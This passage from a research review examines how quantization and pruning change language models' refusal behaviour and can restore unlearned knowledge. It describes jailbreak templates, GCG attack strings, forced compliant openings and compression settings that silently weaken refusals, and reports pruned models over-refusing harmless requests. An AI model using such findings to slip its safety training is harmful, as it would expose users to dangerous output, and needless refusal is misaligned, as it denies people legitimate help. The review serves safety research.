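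Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to rounding, since the two models are so close that most of their weights round to the same values. Later papers repeat the explanation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that a 4-bit step is about 16 times as wide as an 8-bit step, which fits the finding that 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision ones. *QUAIL* (2026) argues that when a change is smaller than half a step, the old and new weights are likely to share a rounded value. This is more accurate than Zhang and colleagues' claim that a change must exceed a full step to show up, because a smaller change can still cross a rounding boundary.

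Shared values may not be the whole explanation. When weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, the few that cross a boundary should preserve the average change, although for changes this small the result may be very noisy. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) estimates the effect from the share of updated weights that changed by at least half a 4-bit step. It reports a higher share for a method that concentrates larger changes in selected layers. However, this measure leaves out smaller changes that cross a boundary, which are the ones that preserve the average.

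Another possible explanation is that unlearning leaves a model in a narrow region of weight settings where the knowledge stays suppressed, so even a modest change to the weights pushes it out. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this idea with a method that aims for a wider region. At 4 bits, models unlearned with this method stay in a nearby region where the knowledge is still suppressed, and they recover less of it under both AWQ and GPTQ.

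Several methods now resist the effect. Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses a higher learning rate but updates only the modules most relevant to the unwanted text. For the unlearning method in the table, it lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but also lowered the score on material the model should have kept, from 51.3 to 35.5. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, though 4-bit models lost some general usefulness. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also keeps memorization low. On the novels, one of its memorization scores was 0.87 at 4 bits, against 94.02 for the 4-bit model without unlearning. On the news articles, its two scores rose by 4.69 and 9.43 points but stayed well below the original model's.

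The effect of compression also depends on how the model stores its new training. *DurableUn* (2026) examined unlearning stored in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model and trained while the main weights stay fixed. Rounding the adapter to 4 bits brought back unlearned knowledge, and the method that removed knowledge best at full precision was the most fragile. The model behaved differently when the adapter was merged into the main weights before quantization, so the result does not apply to every way of deploying the same training.

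The unlearning results show that 4-bit quantization can almost completely reverse a recent change to a model's behaviour with little effect on quality. Whether it does so depends on how training made the change. Safety training resembles unlearning in that it comes late and suppresses something the model could otherwise do. But safety training doesn't have to keep the weights as close as possible to those of an earlier model, so its changes may be larger and more likely to survive quantization. Only tests of refusal can show how often quantization reverses safety training.

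### Refusals in quantized models

Researchers were measuring safety in compressed chat models by 2024. According to Kadadekar, *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) argued that perplexity is a poor guide to safety after compression. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) had more mixed results. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that in that study, moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

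Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, covered more methods, testing 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks. They also wrote 1,067 difficult questions and had people rate the models' answers. Quantizing a finished model could reduce safety, and so could continuing to train it with rounding in place. Two methods of the second kind, QLoRA and STE, did worse, perhaps partly because of the extra training. No method was safest across all benchmarks, models and levels of precision, though AWQ was among those that did well at 4 bits.

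Kadadekar tested the shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models of up to 7 billion parameters. Forty use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at precisions down to about 2 bits. The other 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ models. Kadadekar measured quality by scoring the coherence of each model's answers and comparing them with reference answers. The safety tests covered refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

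Kadadekar calls a compressed model a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Nine combinations met this definition, including 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
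| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Quality here is measured by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. A tenth combination, Mistral 7B at about 2 bits, narrowly missed meeting the definition because its quality fell by 2.12 points. Both 4-bit versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost quality and safety together, so in those cases the drop in quality was a fair warning.

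Kadadekar also checked whether each quality measure rises and falls with each safety measure as precision changes. In all 36 pairings, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A developer who found that stable quality meant stable refusals in one model could therefore be wrong to assume the same of another.

The wording of the refusals was a more useful sign. A model usually opens its refusals with a few stock phrases, and where refusal rates fell, those openings tended to become more varied. Kadadekar combined four measures of this change into an index. The index flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous combinations for safety testing and put 23 of the 45 compressed models in a low-risk group. Since Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using the same 45 models, the index may work less well on other models.

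These results are strong evidence that quality tests can miss a loss of refusals, but weaker evidence that rounding caused the largest losses. Kadadekar ran the GGUF models in one program and used two others for AWQ and GPTQ, but compared all the compressed versions of each model with a single baseline. Some comparisons are therefore also between programs, which may prepare prompts differently. Compression also appeared to raise a small model's quality by more than 8 points, which is odd and may be a sign that something else changed. The size of the worst loss also depends on the measure. It was 68 points on the direct refusal measure, while the largest change found by a language model acting as judge was 57 points.

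The number of bits does not explain the pattern either. In six models, Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.73 points. AWQ changed it by up to 56.82 points and GPTQ by up to 51.36, also at 4 bits. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M models after the full set of safety checks.

### Whether the rounding error itself changes refusal

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made a more controlled comparison on three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya forced each model to start its answer with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The original Qwen 2.5 3B then produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests, and its standard 4-bit version did for 24.2%. The 8-bit version did not differ significantly from the original, and neither did the 4-bit versions of the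 other two models from theirs.

Likelihood did not predict which versions would change. Kaya measured how much probability each version gave to the original model's harmless answers, which is close to what perplexity measures. The 4-bit format MXFP4 did worst on this measure in all three models, but it left Qwen's rate of harmful continuations almost unchanged (−0.7 points). The standard 4-bit format did better on likelihood but raised the rate by 6.2 points. This supports the claim that the usual tests give no warning. Kaya made both versions with the same program, so the comparison avoids the problem of mixed programs.

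A different test, using 400 jailbreak prompts with no forced opening, produced the opposite result. Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 45.0% of requests at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. If rounding simply returned models to their state before safety training, this model should have become more compliant. Kadadekar, by contrast, found losses of more than 20 points in AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B, though the two studies used different prompts and quantization methods.

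Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random versions shifted behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and enlarging or shrinking them changed it roughly in proportion. These findings fit the earlier calculation, in which rounding has no preferred direction on average. But a developer releases one set of rounded weights, whose fixed errors may weaken or strengthen refusal. Quantization could therefore make a released model less safe without warning, even if it has no general tendency to erase safety training.

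### Retained performance and retained safety

Pruning needs a somewhat different argument. Setting a weight to zero removes both its pretrained value and the later change, however large that change was. The danger, as with weight A, is that a weight can score low on ordinary text but matter on harmful requests.

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning and quantization on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses misuse and avoids refusing harmless requests. The table gives each compressed model's scores as a percentage of the original's. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern removes two of every four neighbouring weights, which lets some hardware run the model faster. SmoothQuant stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, while AWQ and GPTQ here use 4 bits for weights only.

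| Method | Llama: knowledge | Llama: safety | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% removed | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 61.1 | 95.7 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 85.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 67.7 | 99.1 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| AWQ | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant | 97.2 | 101.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

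GPTQ is the best example of a hidden loss of safety. Both models kept at least 99% of their knowledge score after GPTQ, but only 84% and 87% of their safety score. AWQ, which uses the same number of bits for the weights, reduced safety much less. That is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's worst AWQ results, although those came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

The effects of pruning differed by model family. Removing half of Qwen's weights without a fixed pattern lowered its safety score by more than a fifth. The same pruning left Llama's safety score intact but lowered its knowledge score, and its reasoning score fell much further, to 40% of the original when Wanda was used. The two Qwen models pruned with the 2:4 pattern scored lower on knowledge but higher on safety than their counterparts without it. Some of the high safety scores may reflect lost ability, because a badly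 damaged model may be unable to give a useful harmful answer.

Across 17 pairs of method and model, three of them distilled, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the compressed models in the same order, and 0 would mean that there is no such relationship. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics tracked performance much more closely, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that developers have to test safety directly.

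Their advice is sound, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 17 pairs, a standard 95% interval around −0.04 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The pairs are also not fully independent, because they all come from two original models. The combined score doesn't show whether a model lost points by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, and the automatic classifier for jailbreaks agreed with human labels only 61.5% of the time.

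A study of medical uses reports refusals separately, which avoids the problem of the combined score. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on medical multiple-choice questions by only 1.7%, less than for any other model it tested. The same model's refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest drop in the study. A developer who chose among these models by how well they kept their accuracy would therefore have picked the one that lost the most refusals.

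## The case that ordinary compression leaves safety intact or improves it

Supporters of this view can accept the losses described so far but call them exceptions. They argue that at the settings most developers use, compression changes refusal rates by only a few percentage points. They also make a bolder claim, with less evidence, that light compression can make a well-trained chat model harder to misuse.

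### Small changes at common settings

At 8 bits, nearly all the evidence supports this view. Kaya compared how often three models and their 8-bit versions continued a harmful reply. The rates changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The automatic judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of requests, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so comparing individual answers would overstate the damage.

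*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 520 harmful requests. Two people labelled 100 answers, and the researchers used these labels to correct the counts from automatic detectors. Overall, the models gave harmful answers to 28.0% of requests at full precision, 27.0% at 8 bits and 30.6% at 4 bits.

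4-bit quantization made these models less safe, by 2.6 points on average. This estimate assumes that the detectors' errors don't depend on precision, which 100 labels are too few to confirm. The effect also varied widely between models. According to a keyword detector, SmolLM2-1.7B failed to refuse 18.5 points more often at 4 bits, while Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed by less than one point.

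*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied both precision and temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Abbas and colleagues summarize the results as showing that standard 4-bit quantization was close to neutral for most models and that temperature had larger effects. Kaya also tested Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that had only small effects on refusal in Kadadekar's study, and found no significant change in either of two models. But in an older comparison, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), 8-bit models kept their safety while 4-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3.

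### Pruning as protection

The idea that compression could improve safety goes back to Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three chat models with 7 billion parameters, without further training. For the main test, they wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each one into ten jailbreak templates, such as a role-play in which the model has no rules. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 classified each answer as a refusal, a failed attempt at the task or a successful one.

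Pruning raised Llama 2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. The benefit peaked when 20% of the attention weights were removed, and at 30% the model was less safe than the original. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately. Mistral Instruct v0.2, which had the lowest refusal rate before pruning, hardly changed.

Attention layers hold about a third of Llama 2 7B's weights, so removing 20% of those weights removes only about 6% of the model and does little to reduce the resources needed to run it. Pruning the MLPs, or all layers evenly, gave smaller gains. The result is therefore better evidence about pruning as a defence than about the 50% sparsity that von Rad and colleagues tested.

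Two further tests in *Pruning for Protection* add little. Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, into the same templates. The original Llama 2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the model with 20% of its attention weights removed refused 5,706. They also tried ten requests with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. It succeeded on four with the original model and on five, four, none and four as sparsity rose from 10% to 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result with no successes, but a standard exact test gives about 0.09, before correcting for the four comparisons.

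*Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, examined several compression methods. Pruning 10% to 30% of the weights and quantizing to as few as 4 bits both raised resistance to jailbreaks, while heavier compression lowered it. Hasan and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall, although in their test pruning 30% already lowered resistance. The improvement at 4 bits agrees with Kaya's finding that Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled fewer jailbreak requests after quantization, but not with the average result for Abbas and colleagues' smaller models.

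### Why removing weights could help

Hasan and colleagues explain their result as regularization. A model with fewer weights may fit the details of its training data less closely and so handle unfamiliar text better, including jailbreak templates. They measured how much of the attention from the words of a harmful task went to other words of the task instead of to the template around it. This share rose with pruning and peaked at 20% pruning, as did the refusal rate. The pruned model also predicted the text of the templates less well than the original did, as measured by perplexity.

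They also pruned simple linear regression models with Wanda's score. When the inputs were strongly correlated and the noise was low, removing 30% of the coefficients lowered the error on new data, though in one such case only from 1.48 to 1.45. With more noise, the error sometimes rose. These results make it plausible that regularization caused the extra refusals, but they don't show that it did.

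*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning has the opposite effect, bringing harmless and adversarial prompts closer together inside the model so that jailbreaks look more like ordinary requests. Both accounts could be right if they apply at different levels of sparsity. Hasan and colleagues' attention measure also fell back after 20% sparsity.

A different explanation is that harmful behaviour depends on particular weights, just as refusal does. Weight A in the earlier example had a large input only on harmful requests, but it could be helping the model either refuse or comply. Pruning calibrated on ordinary text could remove weights of either kind, and a model that lost more of the weights that help it comply would become safer.

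Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that support compliance. They jailbroke each model, collected its harmful answers and scored every weight with a signed version of SNIP:

I_ij = average over examples of W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij

L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly −I_ij, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score makes the harmful answer less likely. SNIP uses the absolute value of the score, which would have mixed these weights with others whose removal makes the harmful answer more likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also ranked high on ordinary instructions.

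Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers in three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest model, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The reduction held even when the researchers forced the model to start its answer compliantly or disabled its ability to refuse. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. Weights found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

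The pruned models kept most of their general ability but became somewhat worse at following instructions. They also refused more harmless questions about financial advice. Fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning had disrupted their ability to give those answers without erasing the underlying knowledge.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed more weights and scored them with Wanda instead of gradients. They had each model answer a range of prompts, sorted the answers with a safety classifier, and computed Wanda scores from the answer tokens alone. They then divided each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones. The weight's own size almost cancels out, so the ratio mainly reflects how much larger its input is when the model answers unsafely. They removed 10% of the weights from one component at a time,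 recomputing the scores after each step, until about 3% of the model was gone. They also searched over sequences of removals and kept those that best preserved safe answers while making unsafe ones less likely.

| Model | Unsafe answers, before → after (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 → 1.17 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.83 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
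| Mistral Nemo | 24.2 → 4.33 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8 → 3.83 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Four automated attacks also succeeded less often against the pruned Mistral 7B, with success rates falling from 46–54% to 0.7–22%. But the model refused nearly half of the harmless test requests, and its usefulness score fell by about 12%. The figures from before pruning for the two versions of Mistral 7B are further evidence that 8-bit quantization alone changes little.

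Both methods use information about safety to choose what to remove. Orgad and colleagues started from harmful answers, and Si and colleagues needed a classifier to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Wei and colleagues also had to know which parts of Llama 2 mattered least for safety to improve it slightly. These studies show that removing some weights can make a model safer, but not that a score computed without labels would choose those weights. Ordinary pruning could remove billions of weights and still miss the tiny set that Orgad and colleagues found.

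Even when a safety signal guides pruning, the results depend on how the weights are selected. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights evenly across Mistral 7B in a single pass, its usefulness score fell to 2.70, and 11.2% of its answers were still unsafe.

### Whether the safer model is only a weaker one

The main objection to all these results is that a damaged model may look safer because it is less capable. If it cannot follow a complicated jailbreak or write a working answer, it will do less harm without being any better at refusing.

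Hasan and colleagues' scoring partly rules out the explanation that pruned models seem safer only because they are less capable. They counted any attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, even if the output was useless. In one of their examples, the pruned model adopts the name and manner of the character described in the jailbreak, then declines the request. They also tested general ability with MMLU, which covers knowledge in many subjects, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and AltQA, which involves finding numbers in documents of about 2,000 tokens, longer than any of the jailbreaks.

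| Attention weights removed | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | AltQA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 6.94 |
| 10% | 48.1 | 17.8 | 52.6 | 7.02 |
| 20% | 47.5 | 18.2 | 52.0 | 7.16 |
| 30% | 47.0 | 15.5 | 48.7 | 7.26 |

At 20% pruning, where refusals peaked, the losses in performance were too small to make a general failure of understanding likely. At 30%, the model was clearly worse at mathematics and at finding facts in long documents, but it was also less safe. If damage alone made models look safer, heavier pruning should have made the model look even safer. The same argument applies to the fall in resistance under heavy compression in *Compressed but Compromised?*.

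Orgad and colleagues tested understanding more directly by asking the pruned models to identify harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. At first the models often refused. When the researchers forced them to begin their answers with a set opening, both abilities were largely intact. In a control experiment, the same method could not remove factual knowledge without also damaging other abilities, so the result is not just a general effect of deleting weights this way.

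Si and colleagues found more mixed evidence. Their pruned model predicted the words of unsafe prompts about as well as before, which suggests that it still understood them. It became much less likely to begin an unsafe answer, and it refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%. But it also became less useful, so some of the improvement may reflect lost ability.

Kaya's results suggest that a general loss of ability doesn't explain why models comply with fewer jailbreaks after ordinary quantization. At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 3B lost the least likelihood of the three models but had the largest drop in jailbreak compliance. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to its weights, likelihood hardly changed, yet jailbreak compliance already fell by 5.8 points. However, the full 4-bit version's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, though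 it stayed about the same on plain harmless requests.

A rough calculation suggests that the model became more cautious without getting better at telling harmful jailbreaks from harmless requests worded like them. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request seems harmful enough, and that apparent harmfulness follows a bell curve for each kind of request. Before quantization, the model failed to fulfil 55.0% of the jailbreaks and refused 9.5% of the harmless lookalikes, which places the centres of the two curves 1.44 standard deviations apart. At 4 bits, the figures were 65.2% and 15.2%, and the distance was 1.42, so almost all of the change came from a lower threshold for refusing. Pruning may have had the same effect on Llama 2, but Hasan and colleagues' benchmarks can't test this because they contain no harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

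### Which conflicts the settings explain

Bit width accounts for part of the disagreement with the studies that found safety losses. At 8 bits, the changes are small in nearly every test. At about 2 bits, Kadadekar rejected three of six models after direct safety checks. Most of the disagreement is about 4 bits, where developers save the most memory before quality drops sharply.

Differences in sparsity explain some of the conflict over pruning. The improvements came from removing 10% to 30% of weights, which Hasan and colleagues took only from the attention layers, whereas von Rad and colleagues removed half. Their pruned Qwen model became less safe. Their pruned Llama model kept its safety score but lost so much reasoning ability that the objection about weaker models fully applies. *Decoding Compressed Trust*, which compared five compression techniques across eight aspects of trustworthiness,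 also found quantization more effective than pruning.

The strength of the original safety training matters too. Hasan and colleagues saw the largest improvement in Llama 2 Chat, the only one of their three models trained with human feedback on its answers. Orgad and colleagues found a possible reason in checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. In the early stages, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect disappeared once they disabled refusal. After the model learned to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, pruning reduced harmful answers even with refusal disabled. An instruction-tuned Mistral 7B without such training behaved like the early checkpoints. This fits Hasan and colleagues' finding that their Mistral model didn't improve, and it doesn't conflict with Si and colleagues' success on Mistral 7B, where refusals rose sharply.

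Training may also affect how easily compression weakens refusal. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports that refusal is concentrated in some models and spread out in others, and that the difference depends on how developers trained the model after pretraining, not on its architecture. The same rounding could therefore affect refusal differently in two models of the same size and design.

Larger models do not always lose less safety when compressed. Kadadekar found the worst losses in a model with 1 billion parameters, but among the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the biggest lost the most. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They quantized the KV cache, which stores activations so that the model does not have to process earlier tokens again. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals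 while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between model families, and no bit width was safe for all of them. Quantizing the cache is different from quantizing weights, but these results give no reason to assume that a large model is safe from either.

The quantization method matters most in the 4-bit comparisons, although it is hard to separate from the software that applies it. In Kadadekar's study, Llama 3.2 1B had the largest losses, with AWQ and GPTQ. Abbas and colleagues found almost no change in the same model with NF4, a 4-bit format that uses no calibration data. Both studies tested the model at 4 bits with requests from AdvBench, so model size, bit width and prompt source cannot explain the difference.

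Kadadekar found large losses of refusal with AWQ and GPTQ, but Kaya's results for Llama 3.2 3B make it doubtful that calibration, which both methods use, is the cause. In Kaya's tests, AWQ left the model's compliance with jailbreaks almost unchanged (+1.0 points), and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points. Both results could in principle be right, since the prompts differed. But Kaya built every version from the same original weights, so the mix of programs in Kadadekar's comparison may explain at least some of the larger losses.

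That explanation does not fully explain the losses in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In von Rad and colleagues' comparison, GPTQ made both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B clearly less safe than AWQ did, and in Kadadekar's work, Mistral 7B refused less often with both methods. Weak safety training might account for Mistral's loss, but it is less convincing as a reason for Llama 3.1's.

A failed conversion seems unlikely to explain the loss of safety in von Rad and colleagues' GPTQ models. One of Kaya's GPTQ conversions, of Qwen 2.5 3B, did fail, and the model's perplexity on ordinary answers rose more than 11,000-fold. But von Rad and colleagues' models kept almost all of their knowledge, so by the usual standards they were successful conversions at a common setting. They are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that ordinary compression leaves safety intact.

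## The case that safety structure survives but stops working as before

On this view, a compressed model that fulfils a harmful request may still represent it as harmful, and may still have the direction that triggers refusals. Compression changes how strongly the request activates that direction, or how later layers respond to it. It would then be inaccurate to say that compression removed the safety structure. Repair might be easy, since a developer would only have to strengthen a signal instead of repeating the safety training.

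This view can be right only if recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. Yeo and colleagues found separate features for the two, and *Knowing without Acting* (2026) likewise describes one axis in the activations for recognizing harm and another for refusing. Adding the refusal axis to the activations on harmless prompts raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 0% to 96% on one set of instructions and to 64% on another. A model can therefore refuse when there is no harm to recognize, so one step can occur without the other.

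### The refusal direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili compressed two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and repeated Arditi and colleagues' search for the refusal direction from scratch in each compressed model. They pruned half the weights, either by magnitude or with Wanda, and quantized with AWQ and LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. They calibrated Wanda on each of the two kinds of text Wei and colleagues had used: ordinary instructions, and harmful requests paired with refusals.

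In every compressed model, the researchers could still control refusal by erasing or adding a single direction. In the quantized models, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99. In the three pruned Llama 2 models, the best direction came from a token four places earlier in the prompt, and in two of them it also came from layer 12 instead of layer 14.

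Chhabra and Khalili argue that this shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization. The table compares the shift with the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, first without the usual chat formatting and then with a string of characters added to stop the model from refusing.

| Pruned model | Cosine with original direction | Plain requests, original → pruned (%) | Added string, original → pruned (%) |
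|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, magnitude | 0.34 | 16 → 60 | 9 → 35 |
| Llama 2, Wanda, harmful requests | 0.35 | 16 → 17 | 9 → 13 |
| Llama 2, Wanda, ordinary text | 0.54 | 16 → 17 | 9 → 24 |
| Llama 3, Wanda, harmful requests | 0.73 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 4 |
| Llama 3, Wanda, ordinary text | 0.90 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 13 |

These numbers don't support the explanation well. In both models, calibrating Wanda on harmful requests moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary text, but it preserved more safety. Two of the Llama 2 models have almost the same cosine, yet one answers 60% of plain requests and the other 17%. Chhabra and Khalili measured attack success only in models whose direction had shifted, so they rely on earlier work for the safety of quantized models.

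The cosines may be low partly because the refusal directions being compared came from different layers or token positions. Activations differ between the tokens of a prompt even in the uncompressed model, so refusal directions at those tokens may be far apart without any pruning. Only one pruned model, Llama 3 with ordinary calibration text, had its direction taken from the same layer and position as the original model's, and it had the highest cosine. To measure how far pruning rotates the direction, researchers would have to compare directions from the same layer and position in both models.

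### A repair that amplifies what is left

Chhabra and Khalili's repair, which they call AIRD, takes the refusal direction r from the original model and uses it to change one layer of the pruned model. It alters the two weight matrices through which the attention part and the MLP write their results:

W_new = W + α·r·rᵀW

They set α to 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. For an input x, the matrix used to write rᵀWx along the direction. After the repair it writes

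rᵀW_new x = (1 + α‖r‖²) · rᵀWx

The repair multiplies the part of the pruned layer's output that lies along the original direction, r, and leaves the rest unchanged. It would have no effect if the layer wrote nothing along r, so a successful repair is some evidence that part of the old signal survived in that layer.

The repair lowered attack success by up to 41% in relative terms. In Llama 2 pruned with ordinary calibration text, attacks with an added string succeeded 24% of the time before the repair and about 14% after it. The rate had been 9% before pruning, so the repair undid about two-thirds of the increase. After magnitude pruning, the repair lowered success on plain requests from 60% to 48%, which is three times the rate before pruning. In Llama 3, the repair stopped at most about two successful attacks in every 100.

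Another 41% reduction came in a model whose refusal rate had barely changed with pruning. Llama 2 pruned with harmful calibration text answered 17% of plain requests, compared with 16% for the original, and the repair lowered this to about 10%. The repaired model therefore refused more than the uncompressed one. The repair seems to strengthen refusal in general, which could also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili found that the repaired models' accuracy on five tests of general ability changed by no more than 2 points, but they did not measure over-refusal. The repair also fills in some of the zeros that pruning created in that layer.

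### Intact directions in models that stopped refusing

Kadadekar applied four internal probes to 17 models, 11 of them quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. In every quantized model, the refusal direction had a cosine above 0.97 with the direction in the unquantized original, even where refusal rates fell by more than 50 points. A cosine of 0.97 is an angle of about 14 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles. The cosine did not distinguish the dangerous models from the others (p = 0.61).

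Two other probes also failed. One measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, and the other measured shifts in its confidence. For the fourth probe, Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest. But the ratio was about the same in models that kept refusing as in models that stopped (p = 0.98), so it can't explain why only some models stopped refusing.

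This may not be as clear a case of surviving structure that no longer works as it looks, because some of Kadadekar's refusal losses may come from differences between the programs that ran the models, as discussed earlier. The direction could have survived because quantization did little harm, while something else, such as a change in prompt formatting, caused the lost refusals. With only 17 models, the probes could also have missed a moderate difference.

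Even if quantization did cause the losses, a high cosine is weak evidence that refusal still works. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages, and the cosine does not measure the length of that difference, any change that moves both averages equally, or anything that happens in later layers. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activity along the direction exceeds 5. In each row of this invented example, the cosine with the original direction is exactly 1.

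| Change | Average activity, harmful requests | Average activity, harmless requests | Model refuses above | Typical harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 5 | Refused |
| Activity halved | 4 | 1 | 5 | Answered |
| Activity lowered by 4 | 4 | −2 | 5 | Answered |
| Later layers need a stronger signal | 8 | 2 | 9 | Answered |

Measuring the length of the difference would reveal the halving but not the other two changes. Kadadekar lists the size of the refusal signal as a question for future work.

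Research on decision margins suggests that both shrinking and shifting are realistic. A margin is the gap between a model's score for the decision it makes and its score for the alternative. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues proposed that quantization shrinks margins by roughly the same factor, and used this to predict changed decisions in 16 language models. In the small decision model *Sirius-Tiamat* examines, quantization instead lowered all margins by a similar amount and added noise. The reduction ranged from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. Decisions with small margins were the most likely to change.

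Kaya directly measured activity along the refusal direction as the model starts to write. In the test where the standard 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 3B continued harmful replies more often than the original, its activity was 0.80 units lower. Halving the rounding error reduced the drop to 0.36, and doubling the error increased it to 2.16. So far, these results fit the idea of a weakened signal.

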